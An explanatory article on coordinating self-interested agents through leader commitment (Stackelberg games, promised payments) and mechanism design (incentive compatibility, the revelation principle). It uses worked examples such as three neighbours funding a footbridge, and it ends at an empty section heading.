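# Mechanism design and leader commitment: two ways to coordinate self-interested agents

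## What is the coordination problem, and what are the two answers to it?

A coordination problem arises when several agents, each acting in its own interest, reach an outcome that is worse for the group than another they could have reached. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on one another, offers two broad remedies. In leader commitment, one agent binds itself to a course of action where the others can see it, and the others respond. In mechanism design, someone writes rules under which each agent's own best choice also serves the group. Both take the agents' self-interest as given and change the choices it leads to.

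### Games and equilibria

A game lists the agents, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing its choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for treating equilibria as predictions. If a forecast is not an equilibrium, people cannot all believe it, because at least one of them would then do something other than what it predicts.

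A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good as any other no matter what the other agents do, so an agent that has one doesn't need to forecast their choices.

Judging outcomes for the group requires a separate standard, the social objective, which here is usually the sum of the agents' payoffs. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't involve that sum, so an equilibrium can score badly on it. This happens in two quite different ways.

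### Opposed interests and uncertain expectations

Myerson illustrates both with two small games. In each, two players choose to be friendly or aggressive without seeing the other's choice. The table gives a player's own payoff, and because the games are symmetric, the same numbers apply to the other player.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Prisoners' dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Friendly | 30 | 50 |
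| Friendly | Aggressive | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive | Friendly | 50 | 40 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 20 | 20 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, aggression is a dominant strategy. It yields 50 instead of 30 against a friendly partner, and 20 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. Turning aggressive always gains a player 20 and lowers the partner's payoff by 30. Since each player considers only their own payoff, both turn aggressive and get a total of 40, when they could have had 60 by both being friendly. Each player's interest conflicts with the group's, and they would reach the same outcome even if they understood the situation perfectly and had discussed it beforehand.

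The stag hunt differs only in what a player earns against a friendly partner. Friendliness is now the best response to friendliness (50 against 40), while aggression is still the best response to aggression (20 against 0), so both patterns are equilibria. Both players prefer the friendly one, but because a friendly player gets 0 against an aggressive partner, a player should be friendly only if the partner is friendly with a probability above two thirds.

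Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the stag hunt in pairs every day. On one island everyone expects friendliness and earns 50, while on the other everyone expects aggression and earns 20. The people are equally rational and have the same opportunities, but anyone on the poor island who was friendly alone would earn 0 instead of 20. The poor island can do better only if everyone's expectations of each other change. An announcement by a respected figure might change them, since people who believe it want to act on it. In the prisoners' dilemma the same announcement would fail, because a player who expected the partner to comply would have at least as much reason to be aggressive as before. Players there will cooperate only if the payoffs, the order of moves, or the rules change.

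### Three neighbours and a footbridge

We can compare the remedies with a slightly larger example. Three neighbours, Anna, Ben and Carl, want a footbridge that costs 90. It is worth 60 to Anna, 35 to Ben and 15 to Carl, or 110 in all, so the group gains 20 by building it. How they divide the cost doesn't change the group's gain, but it matters a good deal to each of them.

Suppose they rely on voluntary payments to a collector. If the payments total at least 90, the collector has the bridge built; otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed this arrangement with a streetlight instead of a bridge.

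Every division of the 90 in which no one pays more than the bridge is worth to them is a Nash equilibrium. Take payments of 50, 30 and 10, which leave Anna a gain of 10 and Ben and Carl 5 each. If Carl gives 9 instead of 10, the total is 89, the bridge isn't built, and he loses his gain of 5. If he gives 11, he gets nothing more for it. The same holds for Anna and Ben. Equal shares of 30 are not an equilibrium, because the bridge is worth only 15 to Carl and he would do better to keep his money.

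In these equilibria, Anna's payment can be anywhere from 40 to 60, Ben's from 15 to 35, and Carl's from 0 to 15. Carl can pay nothing because Anna and Ben value the bridge at 95 between them, enough to cover its cost without him. All three want to reach one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which.

It is also an equilibrium for nobody to pay. If the others give nothing, Anna would have to pay the whole 90 for a bridge worth 60 to her, and Ben and Carl value it even less. The neighbours can also get stuck when everyone offers something. With payments of 20, 15 and 10, the total is 45, and no single neighbour would find it worthwhile to cover the remaining 45. In general, the neighbours are stuck without a bridge whenever the payments total less than 90 and, for each neighbour, the others' payments plus that neighbour's own value come to no more than 90.

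Bagnoli and Lipman think these bad equilibria are fragile. They first eliminate every payment that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. This rules out paying more than one's value, so Anna can be sure that Ben and Carl will never offer more than 50 between them. An offer below 40 from her therefore cannot get the bridge built, and she may as well raise it. They then require each choice to remain a best response when the others occasionally make small mistakes. No equilibrium in which the bridge goes unbuilt survives both steps. The result assumes that the neighbours know one another's values and trust one another to reason this way, and it still leaves open how they divide the cost.

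It also depends on the bridge being all or nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman give a case with two streetlights and two residents, each of whom values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both are worth having, because the second adds 1.3 to the cost and 1.4 to the residents' total benefit. But if the residents contribute 2.3, at least one of them is paying more than 1. That resident can contribute 1 less, lose only the second light, and be better off by at least 0.3. The residents therefore don't fund both lights in any equilibrium of this simple scheme. When contributing less makes the project slightly smaller instead of cancelling it, contributors again face the conflict of interest found in the prisoners' dilemma.

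### When values are private

So far the neighbours have known everything about one another, but usually they would not. What an agent privately knows about itself, such as how much it values an outcome, is called its type. Anna's type is her value of 60. Suppose someone goes door to door asking what the bridge is worth, and people expect to pay according to their answers. Anna admits to 45, Ben to 25 and Carl to 5. The answers add up to only 75, so the bridge doesn't seem worth its cost, even though it would have left everyone better off.

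Economists long thought this was nearly hopeless. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no procedure could secure the right amount of a public good (one that people can enjoy together, like the bridge), because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), quotes the remark as the classic statement of the difficulty. Bagnoli and Lipman expect a similar problem in their own scheme when people are unsure how much others value the good. Each person would lower their payment somewhat, accepting some risk that the total falls short.

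Private information also makes the problem difficult for someone in authority. Maskin (2007) points out in *Mechanism Design* that if a government knew the best choice of public goods, it could simply pass a law prescribing it. In practice, the people who have the information have their own goals, so asking them for it is not enough.

### Commitment and mechanism

Commitment means binding oneself, credibly and visibly, to an action or a rule for choosing one before others choose. The player who commits is the leader, and those who observe the commitment and respond are the followers. For example, Anna might pay a fixed sum first and leave Ben and Carl to cover the rest.

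The difficult word in the definition is "credibly". If two people will play the prisoners' dilemma today and again tomorrow, one might promise to be friendly tomorrow if the other is friendly today. The other has no reason to believe this, because tomorrow is the last round and aggression will then give the higher payoff whatever happened today. Myerson shows how the promise can become believable if tomorrow's game is the stag hunt instead. The players can then agree to be friendly tomorrow if both are friendly today, and aggressive otherwise. Both halves of the plan are equilibria of tomorrow's game, so neither player will want to abandon it. Aggression today gains a player 20 but reduces tomorrow's payoff from 50 to 20, a loss of 30, so the threat of the bad equilibrium is enough to deter it.

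A mechanism is a set of permitted messages or actions for each agent, together with a function that turns the agents' choices into an outcome and payments. Auctions, elections and building contracts are all mechanisms. The neighbours' collection is one too. Its permitted actions are payments, and its function is "build at 90 or more, otherwise refund". The designer is whoever sets the rules. Maskin notes that this may be a government, the seller in an auction, the framers of a constitution or, in a private contract, the parties themselves.

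Rules are incentive compatible when reporting truthfully is in each agent's own interest. Under such rules, the designer can pursue the social objective without knowing anyone's type beforehand, because the agents reveal their types in their reports. For the footbridge, some payment rules make reporting one's true value a dominant strategy, though they have other drawbacks.

Implementation means setting rules that have the desired outcome as an equilibrium. It is partial if some equilibrium yields the outcome and full if every equilibrium does. If Nash equilibrium is the only test, the neighbours' collection implements the bridge only partially, because "nobody pays" is also an equilibrium.

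People often describe mechanism design as coordination without a central coordinator, which is accurate only in the sense that nobody tells the agents what to do. Anna, Ben and Carl decide for themselves how much to hand over, but someone may still have written the rules, and someone may hold the money and return it if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that a collector who can only buy the bridge or give refunds is hardly a central authority, whereas one who can reallocate everybody's goods at will certainly is. Even the collector with limited powers has to follow the rules after collecting the money, which raises the objection that a mechanism is itself a kind of commitment.

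### Where the two ideas came from

The study of commitment began with firms in 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which a leading firm moves first and the others follow, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (English translation 2011). Thomas Schelling extended the subject to bargaining and deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he asked how people can bind themselves to a threat or promise that would leave them worse off to carry out. Much game theory of the 1950s dealt with what coalitions could achieve and assumed that players could make binding agreements. Myerson credits Schelling's questions with leading John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern game theory, to study players who cannot assume that agreements will hold.

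Mechanism design grew out of a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning, properly done, could match the performance of free markets, and Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the debate to the knowledge a planner would need. Hayek argued that this knowledge exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments held by separate individuals, and that much of it concerns passing local circumstances that statistics cannot capture. Prices make it unnecessary to gather this knowledge in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared.

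Hayek's argument suggested comparing economic systems as ways of communicating, but it did not provide a method for doing so. As Myerson (2007) observes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, existing theory could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but this did not prove that a command economy could not do equally well. Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated by the debate's lack of definitions, and in 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants exchange messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. At first, researchers mainly studied how much communication and calculation different systems required. Hurwicz's 1972 paper took into account that participants might lie, introducing incentive compatibility and giving an early proof of its limits. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the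 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory that followed.

Researchers in Moscow were working on much the same problems, but they started from control engineering instead of markets. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates their work on rules from 1969, when Vladimir Burkov began to study organisations whose governing body plans and rewards the work of subordinates who have their own aims. Burkov published his first journal article on the subject in 1970. The Russian and Western researchers did not cite each other in the early years.

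Yuri Germeier, also in Moscow, developed a theory of "hierarchical games" at the same time, publishing a central theorem in 1971 and a book in 1976. Novikov, who belongs to the Moscow school himself, claims that Germeier developed the general mathematics first, but grants that Western economists were independently studying similar schemes in taxation and insurance. Germeier's theory covered both kinds of leader. In one of his games, the leader fixes an action and the follower responds, as in Stackelberg's market. In another, the leader announces a rule making its action depend on what the follower does.

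## How does a leader's commitment move the others?

A leader's commitment changes which choice is best for everyone else. In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, each follower chooses a best response to the commitment. The leader therefore predicts how the followers would respond to each commitment she could make, and picks the one that leaves her best off. The actions and payoffs are the same as in the game without a leader. The only differences are that the leader moves first and cannot revise her move.

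*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) illustrates the effect with a small game. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, Top is a dominant strategy for the leader, since it yields 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The follower expects Top and plays Left, so the leader gets 2.

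If she commits to Bottom before the follower chooses, he responds with Right, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 3. Bottom gives her 1 less than Top in either column, but committing to it moves the follower from Left to Right, which adds 2 to her payoff, so she gains 1 overall. Once he has chosen Right, she would prefer to switch to Top and get 4. If he suspected that she could switch, he would go back to Left.

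### Committing to a mixture

The leader can do better still by randomizing. Suppose she commits to playing Top with probability *p*. The follower then expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Right is a best response as long as *p* is at most one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader expects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*. She therefore chooses the highest *p* at which Right is still a best response, which is one half, and expects 3.5.

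Randomising helps a leader when the followers can learn how often she takes each action but not which one she has taken this time, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. Followers who saw the action itself would simply respond to it, and if they could not observe even the frequencies, the commitment would not affect what they do. Security patrols fit this condition, because an attacker can watch an airport for weeks without knowing where the guards will be tomorrow. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) attribute much of the interest in the subject to such uses, which include placing checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and assigning air marshals to flights.

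At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 3.5 only if he chooses Right. Theorists usually assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Without this assumption, the leader would have no best commitment. A probability of 0.49 gives her 3.49 and 0.499 gives her 3.499, so she could always do better by moving closer to one half.

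In practice she can play Top with probability just under one half and lose almost nothing. If she plays it with probability 0.51, the follower switches to Left and her payoff drops to 1.51. Optimal mixtures are often at the point where the follower is about to switch, because the leader keeps shifting the odds in her favour until she reaches it. A leader who slightly misjudges the follower's payoffs can therefore choose a mixture that makes him switch.

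If two of the follower's actions give him identical payoffs whatever the leader does, she cannot break the tie by adjusting her mixture, and her payoff depends on which action he chooses. For such cases, *Pure or Unstable* (2026) distinguishes the leader's highest payoff from her lowest. The two are equal in any two-player game without such ties.

### When commitment cannot hurt

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. When the players choose at the same time, both randomise evenly and the leader averages zero. If she commits openly to heads or tails, the follower shows the opposite side and she loses every time. She can avoid this by committing to randomise evenly instead.

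Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets*, proved that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, provided the follower breaks ties in her favour. She can commit to her strategy from any such equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy remains a best response.

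They also showed that, by committing, the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. With several followers, the guarantee holds only if they settle on an equilibrium that suits the leader. Followers have no such guarantee. In the matrix above, the follower's payoff falls from 1 when nobody leads to 0.5 when the leader uses her best mixture.

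### Finding the best commitment

Finding the best commitment looks difficult because the follower's response jumps from one action to another as the leader changes her probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm, and von Stengel and Zamir, deal with the jumps by treating each of the follower's actions as a separate case. For a given action *b*, they look for the probabilities *p*(*a*) that are best for the leader among all those that make *b* a best response:

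$$\max_{p}\ \sum_a p(a)\,u_L(a,b)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_F(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_a p(a)\,u_F(a,b')\ \text{ for every } b',\qquad \sum_a p(a)=1,\qquad p(a)\ge 0.$$

Here *u*<sub>L</sub> and *u*<sub>F</sub> are the payoffs of the leader and the follower. The first constraint requires that the follower gain nothing by switching from *b* to another action *b′*. In the example, Left is a best response for the follower when Top has a probability of at least one half, and the most the leader can get in that range is 2. Right is a best response when the probability is at most one half, and the most she can get there is 3.5. She chooses the second range because its maximum payoff is higher.

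Each case is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the follower has 50 actions, there are 50 programs to solve, which is manageable.

Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the programs into one, which usually ran faster in their tests on games with 50 actions per player. In the merged version, the leader draws a pair of actions at random, plays her own and recommends the other to the follower. The merged program is the standard one for a correlated equilibrium, without the requirement that the leader want to play the action drawn for her. Removing a requirement can't lower the best attainable payoff, so a leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

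The method fails with two followers, because they play a game against each other after seeing the commitment. That game may have many equilibria. Even if the followers always choose the one the leader likes best, finding it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem is still NP-hard when the leader has only one action and can only promise payments.

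Private recommendations make the problem tractable again. Conitzer and Korzhyk give the example of a wildlife refuge with two open places, A and B, whose manager wants a lion to show itself. The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if it is in the open elsewhere and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 0 if it meets a human and 1 otherwise. A photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out and not finding it.

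If the manager commits to going to A, the lion can safely go to B, but only while the photographer stays at home. The photographer will stay at home only if the lion is at B no more than half the time, so the manager averages at most one half. If the manager randomises between A and B without telling anyone the result, the lion risks meeting her in both places and hides. The manager's best plan is to choose between A and B by tossing a coin, privately direct the lion to the other place and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, and the photographer has no better than an even chance of guessing where it is, so she is willing to stay at home. The manager gets 1 every time. A single linear program finds such a plan for any number of followers.

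Uncertainty about a single follower also makes the problem hard. If he may be any of several types, each type may respond differently to the leader's one mixture, so each case has to specify an action for every type. With two actions and 30 types, there are more than a billion cases. Finding the best mixture is NP-hard, so cleverer methods cannot avoid the difficulty in general. Even approximating it is hard. According to *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022), when there are *n* types, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader much more than 1/*n* of her best payoff unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution.

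These results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, with *n* variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI published a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. Any claim that a commitment problem needs exponential time has lost its support if it assumed the hypothesis, but it may still be true, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-hardness keeps its meaning because it is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

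Sauerberg and Oesterheld's result on promising payments to a follower of uncertain type needs an extra assumption, but a weaker one than the refuted hypothesis. They assume that, for some problem in NP and some positive δ, which may be very small, no randomised algorithm solves the problem in less than $2^{n^{\delta}}$ time. The new algorithms are far from refuting this assumption.

### Whose objective the leader serves

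The leader in a Stackelberg game maximises her own payoff rather than the social objective, so her commitment may raise or lower the group's total. In Conitzer and Sandholm's matrix, the total is 3 without commitment and 4 when she commits to Bottom. It is still 4 when she commits to the half-half mixture, so the extra 0.5 she gains by randomising comes entirely from the follower.

In von Stackelberg's market, leadership lowers the firms' combined profit. Suppose two firms can produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm leads, its best choice is to commit to producing 60. The follower then produces 30, the price falls from 40 to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900. Together they earn 2,700 instead of 3,200. Customers benefit from the lower price, so whether the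 result is good for the group depends on whether the group includes customers.

Leadership works very well in the stag hunt. A leader who commits to being friendly makes friendliness the follower's best response, and each player gets a payoff of 50. In the prisoners' dilemma the same commitment is useless, because the follower would respond with aggression and leave the leader with nothing. The leader does best to commit to aggression, which she would have chosen anyway.

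The leader needs a commitment that depends on what the follower does, as in the second of Germeier's hierarchical games. If she can observe his choice before acting, she can bind herself to be friendly if he is and aggressive otherwise. He then gets 30 if he is friendly and 20 if he is aggressive, so he chooses friendliness and both get 30. But a leader who cares only about herself would offer less. She could promise to answer friendliness with friendliness only two times in three. Being friendly would then give him 20 on average, the same as aggression, and her payoff would rise to about 36.7. The total would be about 56.7 instead of 60.

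A leader who pursues her own payoff can leave everyone, including herself, worse off than they could have been. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a game in which three players commit one after another, and the leader's best commitment results in payoffs of 2, 1 and 1. Another combination of actions would have given them 4, 4 and 2. The leader cannot bring about that outcome by fixing her own action, because at least one of the later players would gain by responding differently to the choices that lead to it.

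### Promising to pay

Payments give a leader more control. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a party that can influence a game only by promising to pay the players if certain outcomes occur. It cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anybody. It must be able to see what the players do, and they must trust it to pay. The only assumption about the players' reasoning is that they avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

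In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what an agent alone on it would get. An interested party wants them to choose different providers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast and the second agent 10 if both choose slow.

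Fast is now the dominant choice for the first agent. It yields 13 instead of 4 if the second agent chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if the second chooses slow. Slow is dominant for the second agent, yielding 4 instead of 3 if the first chooses fast, and 12 instead of 6 if the first chooses slow. The first agent therefore chooses fast and the second chooses slow, so neither condition for payment is met and the party pays nothing.

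A *k*-implementation is a set of promises that secures the desired outcome at a cost of at most *k*. Monderer and Tennenholtz found that the lowest possible cost of securing a single target outcome is the sum of the most each agent could gain by departing from it alone. Promises about all other outcomes can be as large as necessary, because nobody will collect on them. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by departing alone.

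Promises therefore work differently in the two games of friendliness and aggression. In the stag hunt, the obstacle is mistrust, which a credible promise can overcome at little cost. On the poor island, somebody could promise 25 to any player who is friendly and meets aggression. Friendliness would then be better than aggression against either kind of partner, so everyone would be friendly and nobody would claim the money. In the prisoners' dilemma, the obstacle is a conflict of interest, and the promised money has to be paid in full. Each player gains 20 by turning aggressive against a friendly partner, so securing mutual friendliness costs 40 every time, which is more than the 20 it adds to the players' total.

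The formula also avoids the search for equilibria that makes leadership hard to compute, because it requires only each agent's best departure from a known target. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) uses the approach for this reason. But this advantage depends on having a single target. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when the party would accept any of a set of outcomes, finding the cheapest way to secure one of them is NP-hard.

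Private information can make it impossible to get the desired behavior through promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who should take one action if he is of the first type and another if he is of the second. The party sees only his action, so the rewards it promises can't depend on his type. The reward for the first action would have to be at least 7 more than the reward for the second to persuade the first type, but at least 1 less to persuade the second type. No promise can meet both conditions, however much the party is willing to spend.

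A player inside the game can also make promises, and the other players don't need to work out in advance how to respond. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies software agents that learn by repeated play. While learning, they sometimes choose dominated strategies, and the player who made the promises has to pay for some of these mistakes. The mistakes become rarer, so the average cost per round falls towards zero, and any player can steer the others to a Nash equilibrium of its choice. If some equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the agents would otherwise reach, at least one player must be better off there and so has a reason to take the lead.

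Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the leader commit to a strategy and to payments at the same time. The payment is easy to calculate when there is one follower and the leader's own action is fixed. To get a particular response, she must pay the follower the difference between what he would earn from his best alternative and what he earns from that response. In the prisoners' dilemma, friendliness always costs the follower 20, so she has to pay him 20 for it. Her best plan is to be aggressive herself and pay him to be friendly. She keeps 30 of her 50, and he gets 20, the same as he would without the payment. The total rises from 40 to 50, which is still less than the 60 they would get if both were friendly.

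The two tools can achieve together what neither achieves alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader has two actions and the follower three. The follower's actions are in the rows this time, and the leader's payoff again comes first:

| Follower's action | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

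Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and she gets 0. She would like him to play Left. With payments alone, she would have to pay him 2 to give up Middle, which would use up her whole gain. With a mixture alone, she could make Middle unattractive by sometimes playing Top, but he would then prefer Right, which is never worse for him than Left.

So she plays Top one third of the time and promises him 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of his actions now give him an average of two thirds. He breaks the tie in her favour, which raises her average from 0 to one third. His payoff falls from 2 to two thirds, so their total falls from 2 to 1.

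Payments can also serve as threats. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when three players commit in turn to single actions and payments, the first can promise the third an enormous sum for doing whatever hurts the second most if the second departs from the first's plan. The second player complies, so the first never pays. When several players make promises, the promises may interfere with one another. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes earlier work in which such promises lower the players' total payoff and leave some games with only inefficient equilibria.

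### Anna leads

The three neighbours can now get their footbridge. It costs 90 and is worth 60 to Anna, 35 to Ben and 15 to Carl. Anna knows these values, and before the others choose, she commits to paying 40 if Ben pays 35 and Carl pays 15, and nothing otherwise. Ben and Carl can do no better than accept. The payments come to 90, the collector has the bridge built, and Anna keeps the whole gain of 20. Ben and Carl are no better off than before, because each pays what the bridge is worth to him.

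This solution relies on both of them breaking a tie in her favour. To be safe, Anna could ask for 34 and 14 and pay 42 herself, which would leave her with 18. Ben then gains 1 by paying if Carl pays too, and gets his money back if Carl refuses. Paying is therefore at least as good for Ben as refusing, whatever Carl does, and the same is true for Carl. Refusing is now a dominated strategy, which rules out the equilibrium in which nobody pays, even on Monderer and Tennenholtz's modest assumption about how people reason. If Anna had handed over 42 in advance, Ben and Carl would still have had to agree on how to raise the other 48, and each might have held back because he expected the other to.

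Anna's refusal to pay more than 40 has to be binding. Suppose Ben offers only 30 and Carl pays his 15. Anna would then give up a gain of 15 by refusing to cover the remaining 45. If Ben expects her to give in, he has no reason to offer more. She could bind herself by depositing her 40 with the collector under a contract that releases it only on her terms and forbids her to add to it.

Any of the neighbours could lead. The group would gain 20 in each case, and the choice of leader would affect only how they divide it. If Ben led, he would ask Anna for 60 and Carl for 15, pay 15 himself and keep all 20. If Carl led, he could ask Anna for 60 and Ben for 30 and pay nothing, which would give him 15 and leave Ben with 5.

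Here the leader's interest matches the social objective because she can take her share in money. Every unit that Ben and Carl contribute saves Anna a unit, so she has no reason to waste any of the gain to capture it. A leader in the prisoners' dilemma would do the same if she could charge a fee. She would offer to be friendly if the follower was friendly and paid her 10, which would leave the follower with 20 and her with 40, for the full total of 60. But to charge the others the most they will pay, a leader needs to know that amount. If the bridge were worth only 12 to Carl, he would refuse to pay 15, and Anna's commitment would prevent her from making up the difference.

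## How do incentive-compatible rules align choices without a leader?

Anna could lead because she knew what the footbridge was worth to Ben and Carl. Without that knowledge, she would have to ask them, and they would have reason to understate its value unless the rules were incentive-compatible.

### Messages, outcomes and truthful reports

A mechanism's outcome function turns the agents' messages into a decision *x* and a payment $p_i$ from each agent *i*. An agent with type $\theta_i$ values the decision at $v_i(x,\theta_i)$, and its payoff is that value minus its payment.

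In a direct mechanism, the only message an agent can send is a type, which may or may not be its own. Write $\theta'_i$ for a false report by agent *i* and $\theta_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. The mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if, for every agent, every true type, every false report and every $\theta_{-i}$,

$$v_i\big(x(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-p_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\ \ge\ v_i\big(x(\theta'_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-p_i(\theta'_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

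The left side of the inequality is the agent's payoff from telling the truth, and the right side is its payoff from the lie. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker because the inequality only has to hold on average over the other agents' possible types, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The agent also expects the others to tell the truth.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) that if truth is each agent's best response to the others' truthful reports, whatever the others' types, then truth is also a dominant strategy. Any report the others could make would be truthful for some type, so the condition already covers every possible report.

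The second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, meets the stronger standard. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For example, a painting might be worth 80 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 50, any bid above 50 wins her the painting for 50, a gain of 30, and any bid below 50 gains her nothing. If the highest rival bid is 90, she can win only by paying 90, a loss of 10. In both cases, bidding 80 is at least as good as any other bid.

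### The revelation principle

Most auctions don't reward honest bidding like this. When the winner pays their own bid, a bidder who bids their full value gains nothing, even if they win. In an introduction to the subject for computer scientists, Nisan considers two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, say from 0 to 100, and shows that in equilibrium each bids half their value. If the rival does this, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/50, as long as *b* is at most 50. A bidder with a value of 80 therefore has an expected gain of (*b*/50)(80 − *b*), which is highest when *b* is 40.

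Now suppose the auctioneer asks for the bidders' values and enters half of each as the bid. For the bidder who reports 80, the auctioneer enters 40, which is what she would have bid herself, so she has no reason to report anything else. Everyone reports their true value, and the painting goes to the same person at the same price as before.

The same construction works for any mechanism. Suppose that in some equilibrium, agent *i* sends the message $s_i(\theta_i)$ when its type is $\theta_i$. Build a direct mechanism that collects reported types, works out the message each agent would have sent, and applies the original outcome function *g* to those messages:

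$$g^*(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=g\big(s_1(\theta_1),\dots,s_n(\theta_n)\big).$$

If the others report truthfully, agent *i* faces the same messages from them as in the original equilibrium. Reporting a false type $\theta'_i$ has the effect of sending $s_i(\theta'_i)$ instead of $s_i(\theta_i)$. The agent could have sent that message in the original mechanism and would not have gained, because $s_i(\theta_i)$ was a best response, so it doesn't gain from the false report either. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcome as the old equilibrium for every combination of types.

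This result is the revelation principle. Telling the truth is optimal in the same sense as the original strategies were, either dominant or best only on average. It is best only on average when the auctioneer halves the bids, because a bidder who knew that her rival had reported 20 would report just over 20 and pay about 10 instead of 40. Myerson extends the principle to cover hidden actions as well as hidden information. He imagines a trusted mediator who works out which lies people would have told and which instructions they would have disobeyed, and builds both into the plan. Since "nobody can gain by lying to himself", people then do best by being honest and obedient.

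Because of this principle, a designer who wants to know whether any rules could achieve a goal has to examine only the truthful direct mechanisms. If none of them achieves it, no auction, vote or bargaining procedure will. The mechanism people use need not be direct, since, as Nisan notes, a procedure with several rounds may require much less communication.

Incentive-compatible rules can also have equilibria in which people don't tell the truth. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example in a second-price auction. One bidder values the item at 0 or 2 but always bids 0, and the other values it at 1 or 3 but always bids 3. The second bidder always wins and pays nothing. The first could win only by paying 3, so neither gains by changing their bid. But when the first bidder values the item at 2 and the second at 1, the item goes to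 the person who values it less.

Those strategies are dominated, so careful bidders would avoid them. Other mechanisms have bad equilibria that are harder to dismiss. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at a price in between. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this game has infinitely many equilibria, with gains from trade ranging from zero to the most that any incentive-compatible rules allow.

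### Choosing from a menu

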